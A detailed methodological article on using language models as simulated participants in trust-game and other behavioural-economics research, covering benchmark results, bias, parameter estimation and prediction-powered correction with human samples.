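Centaur is the best-known model of this kind. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of human responses in psychology experiments, including tasks on decision-making, memory and learning. They published the results in *Nature* in 2025. Yutong Xie and colleagues trained Be.FM (2025) on a broader mix of experiments, surveys and research articles.

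*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested Centaur and 19 other models on tasks that include both roles of the trust game. The human data come from MobLab, the classroom platform that Mei and colleagues also used. Trustors start with $100, and any amount they send is tripled.

The table shows results for trustors in three tasks. In one, the model had only the rules. In another, it also had the person's choices in other games, and in the last it had the earlier rounds of the same trust game. "Error" is the average error per person, and "distance" is the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and human distributions. Both are in dollars.

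| Model | Rules only: distance | Other games: error / distance | Earlier rounds: error / distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47.1 | 39.3 / 16.6 | 21.0 / 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 37.3 | 36.5 / 21.0 | 26.4 / 11.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7 | 38.7 / 12.5 | 35.8 / 22.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0 | 39.1 / 9.7 | 31.3 / 14.7 |
| Centaur | 19.3 | 37.5 / 11.4 | 23.5 / 2.6 |

When given only the rules, Centaur came closest of these five models to the human distribution, though its average gap of $19 is still large. In the trustee role, it was further from the human distribution than GPT-4.1, with a distance of 29.9 compared with 19.6.

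Centaur and the general-purpose models both did poorly at using people's choices in other games to predict how much those people would send in the trust game. Earlier rounds of the trust game were much more useful, and almost halved GPT-4.1's error. This comparison is approximate because the tasks used different samples of decisions. Some of the improvement may also come from people repeating their earlier choices, so a researcher should check whether a model predicts better than the rule that people send what they sent last time.

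Models that better predicted individual trustors from their behavior in other games usually reproduced the human distribution less well. Across all 20 models, the correlation between individual error and distance from the human distribution is about −0.8. The smallest general-purpose model, Qwen3-4B, had the lowest individual error (32.7) but one of the largest distances (27.1). The formula for squared error suggests this pattern when a model knows little about each person, because cautious guesses reduce individual errors but together don't look like a human sample.

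The same conflict appears in the overall ranking, where Centaur came second for distributions and 18th for individuals. In the nine tasks where Huang and colleagues compared distributions, the standard deviation of Centaur's answers was on average 93% of the human figure, compared with 53% to 70% for the leading general-purpose models. Its average answers were no better than theirs. Peng and colleagues also tried Centaur as the basis for their digital twins, but it did worse than GPT-4.1. They suggest this may be because Centaur is built on an older Llama model or because the format of their questions was unfamiliar to it.

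Huang and colleagues tested an approach similar to Be.FM's, although Be.FM is not one of the 20 models. They trained Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.3 70B on about 650,000 examples, including trust game decisions, from the same three kinds of source. Across the benchmark, the match with human distributions improved by 46% to 63%, while individual predictions improved by only 4% to 12%. Training on many people's choices teaches a model how a population behaves, which is easier than learning how its members differ.

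The training data included no choices by the people in the test, but it did include other people's choices in the same trust game. The prisoner's dilemma was the only game that the researchers kept out of training. The improvement therefore mostly concerns new players of games that were in the training data. To test whether it extends to a new version of the trust game, a researcher would need to keep that version out of training, as well as its players.

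Critics of Centaur have focused on what its predictions show about human cognition. Binz and colleagues presented the model as a step towards a unified theory of human cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) acknowledges that Centaur predicts behaviour remarkably well but raises theoretical concerns about it. *Not Even Wrong: On the Limits of Prediction as Explanation in Cognitive Science* (2025) addresses the same issue.

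The distinction matters a great deal to someone who wants to know why people send money, and less to someone who only wants to forecast how much they will send. A model could correctly predict that a person will send $5 without showing whether that person expects a return or simply likes to give.

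## Estimating parameters from simulated data

A parameter is a number that describes a population, such as the average share of their money that people send. Economists estimate parameters partly because the estimates apply beyond the experiment that produced them. If economists know how much people care about fairness, they can predict behaviour under rules nobody has tried. A wrong estimate will therefore make those predictions wrong as well.

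Researchers can use trust games to estimate the mean share sent, the distribution of return ratios, the weight people give to unequal outcomes, and the noise in their choices. Before estimating any of these from simulated participants, a researcher has to decide what a simulated answer represents. According to *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), a language model could be a single representative agent whose answers correspond to the most common human response, or it could represent the whole population, with each answer a random draw from human behaviour. Estimating a population parameter makes sense only in the second case.

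### The mean share sent

If *n* trustors each start with an endowment *E* and trustor *i* sends *x*ᵢ, then

mean share sent = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ) ÷ (*n* × *E*)

In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, GPT-4 sent an average of $6.9, a mean share of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for people. Researchers usually report an average with its standard error, the standard deviation divided by √*n*, which measures how much the average would vary if they drew new answers from the same source. That source is the population in a human experiment but the model and its prompt in a simulation, so a simulation's standard error shows how precisely the researcher has measured the model's average, not how close it is to the human average.

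Suppose the standard deviation is $2.00 for simulated amounts and $3.50 for people's amounts, and the model's average is $0.90 too high. The table compares the simulation's standard error with its typical error, which is the square root of the expected squared error.

| Number of answers | Standard error of the simulation | Typical error of the simulation | Typical error with as many people |
|---|---|---|---|
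| 10 | $0.63 | $1.10 | $1.11 |
| 100 | $0.20 | $0.92 | $0.35 |
| 1,000 | $0.06 | $0.90 | $0.11 |
| 10,000 | $0.02 | $0.90 | $0.04 |

More runs shrink the standard error towards zero, but the typical error never falls below $0.90, the gap between the simulated average of $6.90 and the true human average of $6.00. With 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval is about $6.50 to $7.30, which already excludes the human average.

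Treating repeated answers from the same personas as independent can make the simulation's standard error too small. Suppose 53 personas answer ten times each, their average answers have a standard deviation of $1.00, and each persona's answers vary around its average with a standard deviation of $1.50. A researcher who treats the 530 answers as independent gets a standard error of $0.08. The correct figure is $0.15, because the answers come from only 53 personas.

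Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, propose limiting the number of simulated answers. In their example, 40% of real students answer a test question correctly, but 60% of simulated students do. A confidence interval built from six or fewer simulated answers is too wide to be useful, while one built from 18 or more is so narrow that it misses the true 40%.

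Researchers can choose how many simulated answers to use by testing different numbers on similar questions for which they have human answers. For each number *k*, they calculate an interval from the first *k* simulated answers to each question and count how often it misses the human result. They then choose the largest *k* for which the share of misses stays within a limit at that *k* and every smaller one. For 95% intervals, the limit is 2.5% instead of 5%, to allow for sampling error in the human results.

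A researcher could do the same for the trust game, but would need human results from many similar games. With fewer than 40 games, a single miss would exceed the 2.5% limit. The method also guarantees accuracy only on average across similar questions, so the interval for one unusual version of the game could be wrong.

### How many people a simulation is worth

The expected squared error of an average combines its bias and its sampling error:

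expected squared error = bias² + variance ÷ *n*

With unlimited simulated answers, only the squared bias remains. With a random sample of *n* people there is no bias, so only the sampling error remains. The two are equally accurate when

*n* = human variance ÷ bias²

GPT-4's average was about $0.90 too high. If people's amounts have a standard deviation of $3.50, the break-even point is 12.25 ÷ 0.81, or about 15 people. Asking 16 people would therefore give a better estimate than running GPT-4 a million times. Matching 15 people is not a high standard, because their average would also have a typical error of $0.90. By the same formula, the model in the test question example is only as accurate as an average from six students.

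For a treatment effect, both conditions contribute sampling error, so the variance doubles:

*n* per condition = 2 × human variance ÷ bias²

GPT-4's gap between the trust game and the dictator game was about $1.8 too small. The break-even point is 24.5 ÷ 3.24, or about eight people per condition. It depends on how much people vary:

| Human standard deviation | Average sent in the trust game | Gap between the two games |
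|---|---|---|
| $2.94 (original experiment) | 11 people | 5 per condition |
| $3.50 (assumed above) | 15 people | 8 per condition |
| $3.87 (source of the human average) | 18 people | 9 per condition |

The bias is the least certain number in this calculation, because the human average is also an estimate. *How to identify trust and reciprocity* (Cox, 2004) obtained that average from 32 students at the University of Arizona. Its standard error is $0.68, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about $4.60 to $7.40 and includes GPT-4's $6.9. The true bias could be $2.3, and then a sample of three people would estimate the human average better than GPT-4 does. It could also be zero, and then no human sample of any size would beat unlimited simulated answers.

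Sampling error in the human average also makes the bias look larger than it is. On average, it adds the squared standard error, about 0.47, to the squared gap. The unrounded gap is $0.93, which is 0.86 when squared. Subtracting 0.47 leaves about 0.4, giving a bias of about $0.63 and a break-even point of 31 people instead of 15. This correction is rough because it relies on the same 32 students.

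The calculation also assumes that the human participants are a random sample of the population of interest. Fifteen students from one university could easily be a biased sample of adults in general. A researcher planning a new experiment doesn't know the model's bias, because calculating it requires the human result that the simulation is meant to predict. Estimating the bias from a similar game is risky, since GPT-4's reaction was too weak in one of the paired games and too strong in the other.

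Some human effects are too uncertain to use for calculating a model's bias. Cox's trustees returned $4.94 on average when a trustor had chosen to send them money, but $2.06 when they received the same amounts automatically. He took the difference as evidence of reciprocity. *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects* (Mayo, McCabe and Krueger, 2020) and *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity* (Drucker, Horn and colleagues, 2026) replicated his experiment online. Both confirmed his evidence of trust, but neither confirmed his evidence of reciprocity. A model whose trustees return the same amount in both cases would be off by $2.88 compared with Cox's result, but might not be wrong compared with the replications.

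### The distribution of return ratios

Researchers can describe trustees' return ratios with a Beta distribution. They can calculate its parameters, α and β, from the mean μ and variance *v* of the ratios:

α + β = μ(1 − μ) ÷ *v* − 1

α = μ × (α + β)

The sum α + β measures how similar the trustees are. It depends on the variance, so halving the standard deviation makes it at least four times as large. The table shows the effect of too narrow a spread when the mean is correct, at 0.372. A standard deviation of 0.25 is plausible for individual trustees in the original experiment.

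| Standard deviation | α + β | Trustees who return less than 5% | Trustees who return less than a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.7 | 8% | 50% |
| 0.125 | 14 | under 0.1% | 39% |
| 0.0625 | 59 | practically none | 27% |

Trustors break even when trustees return one third of what they receive. They would lose money half of the time with the widest distribution, but only about a quarter of the time with the narrowest. A researcher who estimated the narrowest distribution from a silicon sample would think that trusting people is much safer than it is. The researcher might then overestimate how much real trustors dislike risk when explaining why they hold money back.

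Even with the correct spread, a Beta distribution can't describe trustees who return exactly nothing, because it gives any single value a probability of zero. In Cox's experiment, nine of the 26 trustees who received money kept all of it. A better description has a separate parameter for the share of trustees who return nothing and uses the Beta distribution for the rest. This share would be about 35% for Cox's trustees, but 0% for the two chatbots that Mei and colleagues tested, since both always returned some money.

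### The weight given to unequal outcomes

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that many people care about how their payoff compares with the other player's. In their model, a person's satisfaction, or utility, is

*U* = own payoff − *b* × (amount behind the other player) − *a* × (amount ahead of the other player)

The weight *b* measures how much someone dislikes being behind, and *a* how much they dislike being ahead. (Fehr and Schmidt call them α and β, which would be confusing next to the Beta distribution.) A selfish person has weights of zero.

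In the original trust game, a trustee who has received money has more than the trustor. Returning $1 costs the trustee $1 but reduces the gap between the players by $2, so the trustee's utility changes by 2*a* − 1. A trustee with *a* below 0.5 therefore returns nothing, and one with *a* above 0.5 returns money until both players have the same amount, which means returning $10 if the trustor sent $5.

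Suppose half of the trustees are selfish and return nothing, while the other half are fair-minded, with *a* = 0.8, and return $10. The average is $5. A language model that gives only typical answers might return $5 every time, which matches the average but is not what any of these trustees would do. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, only a trustee with *a* = 0.5 would be willing to return $5, because that trustee is indifferent between all amounts from $0 to $10. The researcher would therefore estimate *a* = 0.5 for everyone.

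The mistake becomes visible when the rules change. The next table varies how much the trustor receives for each dollar the trustee returns.

| Trustor receives per dollar returned | Selfish trustees return | Fair-minded trustees return | True average | Predicted if everyone has *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $0 | $10.00 | $5.00 | anything from $0 to $10 |
| $2.00 | $0 | $6.67 | $3.33 | $6.67 |
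| $0.50 | $0 | $13.33 | $6.67 | $0 |

The prediction is twice the true average when returned money doubles in value, and zero when it loses half its value.

To avoid this, researchers can fit a mixture model, which estimates the weights of several types of people and the share of the population that each type makes up. For two types, the probability of observing one person's choices is

share of type 1 × P(choices | type 1) + share of type 2 × P(choices | type 2)

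A mixture model works best with several choices from each person, because a single return of $0 could come from a selfish trustee or from a fair-minded one who made a mistake. Simulated participants also need personas that stay consistent from one choice to the next. If the language model doesn't produce any selfish trustees, the mixture model can't recover them.

Human preferences may vary more than a split between selfish and fair-minded people suggests. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), participants chose between randomly generated payoffs for themselves and another person. Most valued both payoffs, usually their own more, but a third of them put a negative weight on the other person's payoff. A simulation that produces only selfish and generous participants would miss this group.

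Simulated averages can also distort both weights at once. Wang and colleagues found that GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen gave away more than people did in the dictator game, which suggests a higher *a*. As responders in the ultimatum game, all their models except DeepSeek were willing to accept less than people were, which suggests a lower *b*. If the smallest offer that someone accepts is *m* out of $100, and *m* is below $50, then

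*b* = *m* ÷ (100 − 2*m*)

Someone whose smallest acceptable offer is $30 has a *b* of 0.75, while someone who would accept as little as $10 has a *b* of 0.125. The offers differ by a factor of three and the values of *b* by a factor of six, so a bias in the choices can become a much bigger bias in the parameter. This error wouldn't show up in trustees' choices in the original trust game, because trustees end up with less than the investor only if they return more than an equal split.

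The estimated weights also depend on applying the rules in the prompt. Xie and colleagues' prompt does not give the trustee $10 at the start, as the original game does. If the trustor sends $5, the trustee can therefore equalise the payoffs by returning $5 instead of $10. A researcher who applied the original rules to these answers could mistake an equal split for one that favours the trustee.

### The noise in people's choices

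People don't always choose the option that a model of their preferences ranks highest. A logit choice model allows for this by making better options more likely but not certain:

P(*x*) = exp(λ × *U*(*x*)) ÷ the sum of exp(λ × *U*(*z*)) over all options *z*

When λ is 0, people choose at random. The larger λ is, the more consistently they choose the best option. Suppose two options differ in utility by $1. If people choose the better one 73% of the time, λ is 1.0. If simulated participants choose it 95% of the time, λ is 2.9. If they choose it every time, λ has no finite estimate.

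The temperature setting alone can produce such a difference in λ, because the logit formula has the same form as the formula for temperature. If a model's answers follow a logit model with a certain λ at temperature 1, then at temperature *T* the parameter becomes λ ÷ *T*. This relationship is exact when the model answers without reasoning first. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.05 therefore makes λ 20 times as large. Xie and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and Mannekote and colleagues used 0.05, so an estimate of λ from either data set would partly reflect the researchers' choice of temperature.

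λ is hard to interpret even with human data. If researchers fit a single set of preferences to selfish and fair-minded people together, the differences between them look like mistakes and lower the estimated λ. With simulated data, researchers can also mistake noise for differences in preferences. Wang and colleagues found that smaller models without personas gave more varied answers, and interpreted this as greater heterogeneity in preferences. But each model's answers all came from the same prompt, so the variation could just as well be noise.

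### Results from survey and game data

Simulated data can be misleading even when the averages look right, as an early large test showed. In 2023, political scientists had ChatGPT 3.5 answer as 7,530 real participants in the American National Election Study, using details such as age, race, income and party. It rated how warmly each person felt towards various groups from 0 to 100. The simulated averages were all within one standard deviation of the human averages, but the simulated ratings usually varied less than the human ones.

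The researchers then ran regressions to estimate how much the ratings change with each characteristic when the others stay the same. Of the coefficients estimated from simulated data, 48% differed significantly from their human counterparts. About a third of those had the opposite sign, so a characteristic that went with warmer feelings in the simulated data went with colder ones in the human data, or vice versa.

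They also calculated how many people a new study would need for a 99% chance of detecting a change in hostility between the parties since 2012. They got 33 from the simulated data but almost ten times as many from the human data. The same prompt also produced noticeably less extreme ratings in July 2023 than in April. Newer models may do better than ChatGPT 3.5, but estimates from any model that its provider can update may change even when people haven't.

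More recently, in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo fitted models of behaviour to simulated games. In the public goods game, one parameter is how much a player's contribution rises when the others contribute one more token on average. It is about 0.5 to 0.7 for people. It was 0.47 to 0.70 for the largest Qwen 2.5 model, depending on the temperature, and at most 0.23 for a much smaller one.

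The largest model almost matched people on this parameter but still played the repeated game differently. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while contributions from models of every size rose slightly on average. Teo concludes that the models did not update their expectations the way people do when they see what others contribute.

An average can also hide a mixture in the beauty contest. A player who expects random guesses, which average 50, should guess 33, and one who expects others to guess 33 should guess 22. The human average is 36.7, which Teo notes falls between a cluster of guesses from 22 to 33 and a smaller one near 50 and above. Each Qwen model's guesses were concentrated on one or two values, so they could not reproduce this mixture.

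*Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* uses a language model to describe human choices instead of replacing them, and gets a more favourable result. Jackson and colleagues prompted the model with trait scores such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5, Risk Aversion: 4 out of 5" and looked for the scores that best reproduced human choices. Their data include 119,147 decisions in ten game roles, among them the trust game roles. Three traits (risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust) were enough to match the human distributions closely.

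For each of 1,734 people who had played at least five roles, the researchers also looked for a single set of scores that fitted the person's choices across games. The best-fitting sets formed fewer than a dozen clusters. Scores estimated from a person's other games predicted their choices in a game the researchers had left out. For almost all participants, these predictions compared well with those of machine learning models trained directly on human choices in that game.

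This approach keeps the mixture of types visible because the types and their proportions come from human data. But the scores are harder to interpret than Fehr and Schmidt's weights. A trust score of 4 out of 5 is defined only by how a particular language model behaves when given it, so another model might need a score of 3 to make the same choices. Jackson and colleagues warn that a good fit doesn't prove that the traits are people's real motives.

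### Using one model to calibrate another

Estimated parameters can also guide the design of AI systems. In *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, Yan and colleagues are concerned that people may trust AI systems too much or too little. They substitute GPT-4.1 for human trustees and suggest that changes in its expectations may reflect changes in the public's judgements. Although Yan and colleagues do not do this, a developer could use these estimates as the human standard for how much another AI system should trust a doctor or a business leader.

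That would be circular, because the supposed human standard would come from a model. The true error is

system's difference from people = system's difference from the reference model + reference model's difference from people

A developer who tests the system only against the reference model cannot measure the last term. For example, if the developer adjusts the system until it sends $6.9, as GPT-4 did, the measured error is zero, but the system still sends about $0.9 more than Cox's participants. Testing the system against several other models may not reveal this error, since models trained on similar texts can share a bias.

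Measuring that last term requires human data. Hullman (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, argues that adjusting prompts or models until their answers look human can be useful for exploration but lacks the statistical guarantees usually needed to confirm a hypothesis. Corrections based on human data can provide such guarantees under explicit assumptions, although *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) points out that the guarantees apply only to the corrected estimate, not to the simulated answers.

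## Combining simulated data with a human sample

A researcher can't know a simulation's error without human data, but a modest human sample is enough to measure the error and subtract it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Recruit a random sample of people, record background details such as age, job and attitudes, and have them play the trust game.
2. Have the model simulate the same people from their background details, without seeing their choices.
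3. Subtract the people's average from the average of their simulated counterparts. The result is an estimate of the model's error.
4. Simulate many more people from the same population and subtract the error from their average.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed this method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for machine-learning predictions in general, with examples from astronomy, ecology and protein research. Social scientists have since applied it to simulated participants.

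### A worked example

Suppose 100 people send 0.50 of their money on average, their simulated counterparts send 0.69, and 10,000 further simulated participants send 0.68. The model's estimated error is 0.19, so the corrected estimate is

0.68 + (0.50 − 0.69) = 0.49

The correction uses two samples, so both contribute to the uncertainty. With *n* people and *N* further simulated participants,

standard error = √(variance of (real − simulated choice) ÷ *n* + variance of simulated choices ÷ *N*)

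The 95% confidence interval is the corrected estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With 10,000 simulated participants, the simulated sample's contribution to the standard error is negligible, and the precision depends on how closely each simulated choice follows the choice of the person it represents.

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.35 for people and 0.20 for simulated participants. The table shows the margin of error for two values of ρ, the correlation between real and simulated choices.

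| ρ | People only | Full correction | Best weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | ±0.069 | ±0.072 | ±0.067 |
| 0.6 | ±0.069 | ±0.055 | ±0.055 |

When ρ is 0.2, the full correction is slightly worse than ignoring the model, because the simulated choices add more noise than information. In this example it helps only if ρ is above about 0.29. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this problem by giving the simulated data a weight λ:

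corrected mean = human mean + λ × (mean of further simulated participants − mean of simulated counterparts)

A weight of 0 ignores the model, and a weight of 1 gives the full correction. If σₕ and σₘ are the standard deviations of the human and simulated choices, the best weight for a mean is

λ = ρσₕ ÷ (σₘ × (1 + *n*/*N*))

For ρ = 0.2, the weight is about 0.35, which gives an estimate of 0.497. The researcher estimates the weight from the data, and the resulting estimate is essentially never less precise than one from the human sample alone.

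The size of the model's average error doesn't appear in these formulas because the correction removes it. A model that predicts $3 too much for every person is as useful as the same model without that bias. The predictions help only if they differ between trusting and cautious people, so running the same prompt 10,000 times without a persona is useless here, even if the average matches the human one.

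### What the guarantee requires

The human participants and the additional simulated participants must represent random samples from the same population. Xie and colleagues' 53 personas wouldn't qualify, since they don't represent any population. A researcher could instead take profiles from a large survey that asked the same background questions. If the 100 people are students and the profiles describe adults in general, the error measured among students may differ from the error among other adults. Weighting the sample can help when the researcher knows how the two groups differ. If the people and the profiles all come from one university, the corrected estimate describes only that university's students, however many the researcher simulates.

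The model must also be independent of the human sample. If the researcher adjusts the prompt until it fits these 100 people, the measured error will be too small. The researcher can instead adjust the prompt on half of the people and measure the error on the other half. The model's training data can include earlier trust games, because any effect they have on its answers is part of the error that the researcher measures and removes. The counterparts and the further participants need the same model version, prompt and temperature so that the measured error applies to both.

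*Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023), an independent check of the method, reports that the method's confidence intervals contain the true value as often as they should, while those from an earlier correction by Wang, McCormick and Leek do so only under very strong assumptions. Researchers should therefore check which correction their software package uses.

### How many people the simulation adds

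With the best weighting and unlimited simulated participants, *n* people give the same precision as

effective sample size = *n* ÷ (1 − ρ²)

people would without a simulation. The next table applies this to 100 people, together with the version of the formula for a limited number of simulated participants, in which ρ² × *N* ÷ (*n* + *N*) replaces ρ².

| ρ | 100 further simulated | 1,000 further simulated | Unlimited |
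|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 102 | 104 | 104 |
| 0.35 | 107 | 113 | 114 |
| 0.6 | 122 | 149 | 156 |
| 0.8 | 147 | 239 | 278 |

A correlation of 0.2 between simulated and human responses adds 4% to the effective sample size, and a correlation of 0.6 adds 56%. Simulating more than about ten times as many participants as there are people in the human sample makes little difference unless the correlation is high.

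Measured correlations are mostly near the top of this table. Peng and colleagues' digital twins, for example, reached about 0.2. In *The Mixed Subjects Design*, Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) propose treating simulated answers as "potentially informative observations" and human answers as the gold standard. They combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. According to Hullman and colleagues, the result was at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions would be. By the formula, that gain corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* reported gains of up to 14% in two large social surveys, and a 14% gain corresponds to a similar correlation.

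Better models should raise the correlation, but people's own inconsistency limits it. Suppose people play the trust game twice, two weeks apart, and their two choices correlate at 0.5. Even a simulation that perfectly reproduced each person's lasting tendencies would miss whatever changes from one session to the next. Its correlation with a single choice would be at most √0.5, or about 0.71, so it could at best double the effective sample size.

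### Treatment effects and costs

In an experiment, the researcher can correct each condition's average and then subtract one from the other. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) describe software for this in *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*. They recommend having the model predict each person's choice in both conditions when the two predictions are positively correlated. For example, each simulated participant could play both the trust game and the dictator game, even if each real person plays only one. Differences between generous and cautious participants then largely cancel out in the subtraction.

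If the real people play both games too, the correlation that matters is between their real and simulated *changes* from one game to the other. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, point out that this correlation can differ greatly from the one within each game. A model might predict who is generous but not who sends more when the other player can repay them. Its simulated data would then add little to an estimate of the treatment effect.

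Van Loon and Kanopka also show how to divide a budget between recruitment and simulation. In their example, a person costs $5, a prediction costs one cent, and the researcher has $5,000. Recruiting 1,000 people without simulation gives a standard error of 0.0595. Recruiting 970 people and simulating 7,500 more participants in both conditions lowers it to 0.0431, which would take about 1,900 people without simulation.

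The example uses artificial predictions, which Van Loon and Kanopka generated by adding noise to the outcomes. Their correlations with the outcomes are roughly 0.64 and 0.77. With a correlation of 0.2 and one prediction per person, even the best split of the $5,000 would be equivalent to a sample of only about 1,020 people. The prices also leave out the cost of learning enough about each person to simulate them, such as the long questionnaires behind the digital twins.

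The same example shows why researchers should choose their method before seeing the data. The true effect is 0.30, and the software offers seven ways to estimate it. The human data alone give 0.50, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.76, while one of the corrected estimates is 0.18, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.37. Both intervals contain the true effect, but only the first excludes zero, so researchers who ran all seven methods could report whichever result best supported their hypothesis.

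### When a simulation can stand alone

In *Large Language Models*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) distinguish two uses of model output that need different safeguards. In a prediction problem, a researcher wants to forecast an outcome and know how accurate the forecasts are. In an estimation problem, the researcher wants the value of a parameter.

Prediction requires "no training leakage", meaning the test data don't overlap with the model's training data. For the trust game, a researcher could use a model with fixed, published weights and test it on experiments that appeared after its release.

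Hullman and colleagues describe another way to measure accuracy when leakage is possible. The researcher lists every version of the game they want to study, such as the 24 combinations of four endowments, three multipliers and two starting sums for the trustee. People then play a random selection of these versions. The researcher uses part of that selection to choose the prompt and the rest to measure the model's accuracy. This works even if the model has memorised some versions, because the random selection contains, on average, the same proportions of familiar and unfamiliar versions as the full list. The method does not measure accuracy on versions outside the list.

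Estimation requires a validation sample of people whose choices the researcher can compare with simulated ones. Even accurate predictions can bias an estimate if their small errors are related to the variable under study. Suppose men send $0.65 more than women, and a model predicts $0.30 too much for men and $0.30 too little for women. With equal numbers of each, its overall average is right, but it estimates the sex difference at $1.25, almost twice the true figure. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which a model's labels were 90% accurate. When the researchers used these labels in a regression as if they were human labels, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

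Ludwig and colleagues show that, without a validation sample, estimates can depend heavily on arbitrary choices. In applications to finance and political economy, changing the model or the prompt's wording altered the size, sign and statistical significance of their estimates. They conclude that simulated participants can "amplify – but not fully replace" a small sample of human responses.

### Exploring and confirming

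Hullman and colleagues accept uncorrected simulations for exploring ideas but not for confirming hypotheses. They object to "validate-then-simulate", in which researchers show that a model reproduces some human results and then use it without correction on related questions. Xie and colleagues' trust games are one of their examples. GPT-4 reacted in the same direction as people in those games, but this doesn't guarantee it will do so in the next one.

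Hullman and colleagues see less risk in "simulate-then-validate", where the simulation only helps to decide which study to run with people. But it can still waste money on human studies of effects that appear only in the simulation. They cite a replication by Cui and colleagues of 156 psychology and management experiments, in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. The models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

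These figures would make statistical significance in a simulation a very poor filter. If a researcher had 100 ideas for increasing trust, of which ten worked, about eight of the ten good ideas and 75 of the 90 bad ones would pass. Only about 10% of the ideas that passed would work, the same as if the researcher had picked at random. The filter may be somewhat better than this, because both rates are the highest that Cui and colleagues found, and some of the non-significant human effects may be real. Ranking ideas by the size of the simulated effect is more promising, because simulated and human effect sizes in the same 156 experiments were correlated at about 0.5.

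Correcting simulated data requires enough human participants to estimate the model's error reliably, and a sample that large may already be enough to answer the research question. Hullman and colleagues think the extra work of correction is easier to justify when precision is valuable and people are expensive to recruit, as in some health studies.

### The case for wider use

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, they argue that researchers could develop simulations accurate enough to use the data as if it came from people. They treat whether researchers *should* do this as a separate question.

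Some of the arguments for simulating participants are practical. Anthis told Stanford University (2025) that research with people can be "time-consuming, expensive, and hard to replicate". Researchers could use simulations to test assumptions cheaply, run pilot studies and help estimate sample sizes. Other supporters point out that simulated participants don't tire during long questionnaires, and that models might represent people who are hard to recruit, such as political elites, small minorities or people who lived in the past.

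The argument about cost is strongest for pilot work, where a mistake does little harm and the human study that follows can reveal it. It is weakest for people whom researchers can't recruit, because nobody can check the results. There is also little evidence for new situations. As Hullman and colleagues note, Anthis and colleagues reviewed 53 comparisons of models with people and found only one that tested the models on new scenarios. Future models may simulate people well in new situations, but showing this will take new human data.

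### Deciding by purpose

Whatever the purpose, the researcher should fix the model, prompt and settings in advance. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) found that very few of these choices are needed to dramatically change how well a silicon sample matches people.

A researcher can use a model to test instructions even if its results don't match human averages. If simulated participants try to send $12 out of $10, or forget that the amount triples, a sentence in the instructions may be unclear. A short pilot in which a few people explain the rules in their own words can be enough for validation, but it is still necessary because a model trained on text about the trust game may correctly follow instructions that confuse a newcomer.

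Planning the sample size requires a standard deviation, which should come from people who played under similar rules. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two conditions at the usual 5% level,

people per condition ≈ 15.7 × variance ÷ difference²

If the difference is $1.00 and people's amounts have a standard deviation of $3.50, the study needs about 192 people per condition. A simulation whose amounts vary too little, with a standard deviation of $1.50, would suggest 36, and a study of that size would have only about a 23% chance of detecting the difference. An exaggerated simulated effect would shrink the planned sample further, so it is safer to plan for the smallest difference that would matter. Combining the human data with a simulation reduces the 192 by a fraction of about ρ², to 185 if ρ is 0.2 and 123 if it is 0.6. As Chen and colleagues warn, counting simulated answers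 as real ones makes the planned sample too small.

To help choose among designs, a simulation only needs to rank them in roughly the right order. A researcher with 30 versions of the instructions could run human tests of the five with the largest simulated effects and a few picked at random from the other 25. If the random ones do just as well, the ranking did not help. The final report should mention all 30 versions, and the effect of the version that does best should be estimated again with new participants, since the best of several noisy results is usually due partly to luck.

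Estimating a parameter requires a random human sample and the correction described above. A pilot study can show whether the simulation is worth including, although 100 people give only a rough answer. If the pilot correlation is 0.2, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 0.38, which would mean a gain of 0 to 17%. Unless the correlation is clearly higher than that, the money is probably better spent recruiting more people. Reporting the human-only estimate next to the corrected one is also useful. An uncorrected simulation is more accurate than a human sample only when the sample is smaller than the break-even size, which was about 15 people for GPT-4's average.

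The correction is impossible for a group with no human data, because the model's error can't be measured. A researcher can check the simulation on similar groups, such as neighbouring countries where people have played the game, but the model may be less accurate for the group of interest. Until some of that group's members have played, the simulated results are hypotheses. Even a small sample helps. With the standard deviations used above and a correlation of 0.2, a researcher could estimate the model's error in the average share sent to within about 13 percentage points from a random sample of 30 members, which is enough to detect an error as large as the 19 points in the worked example.
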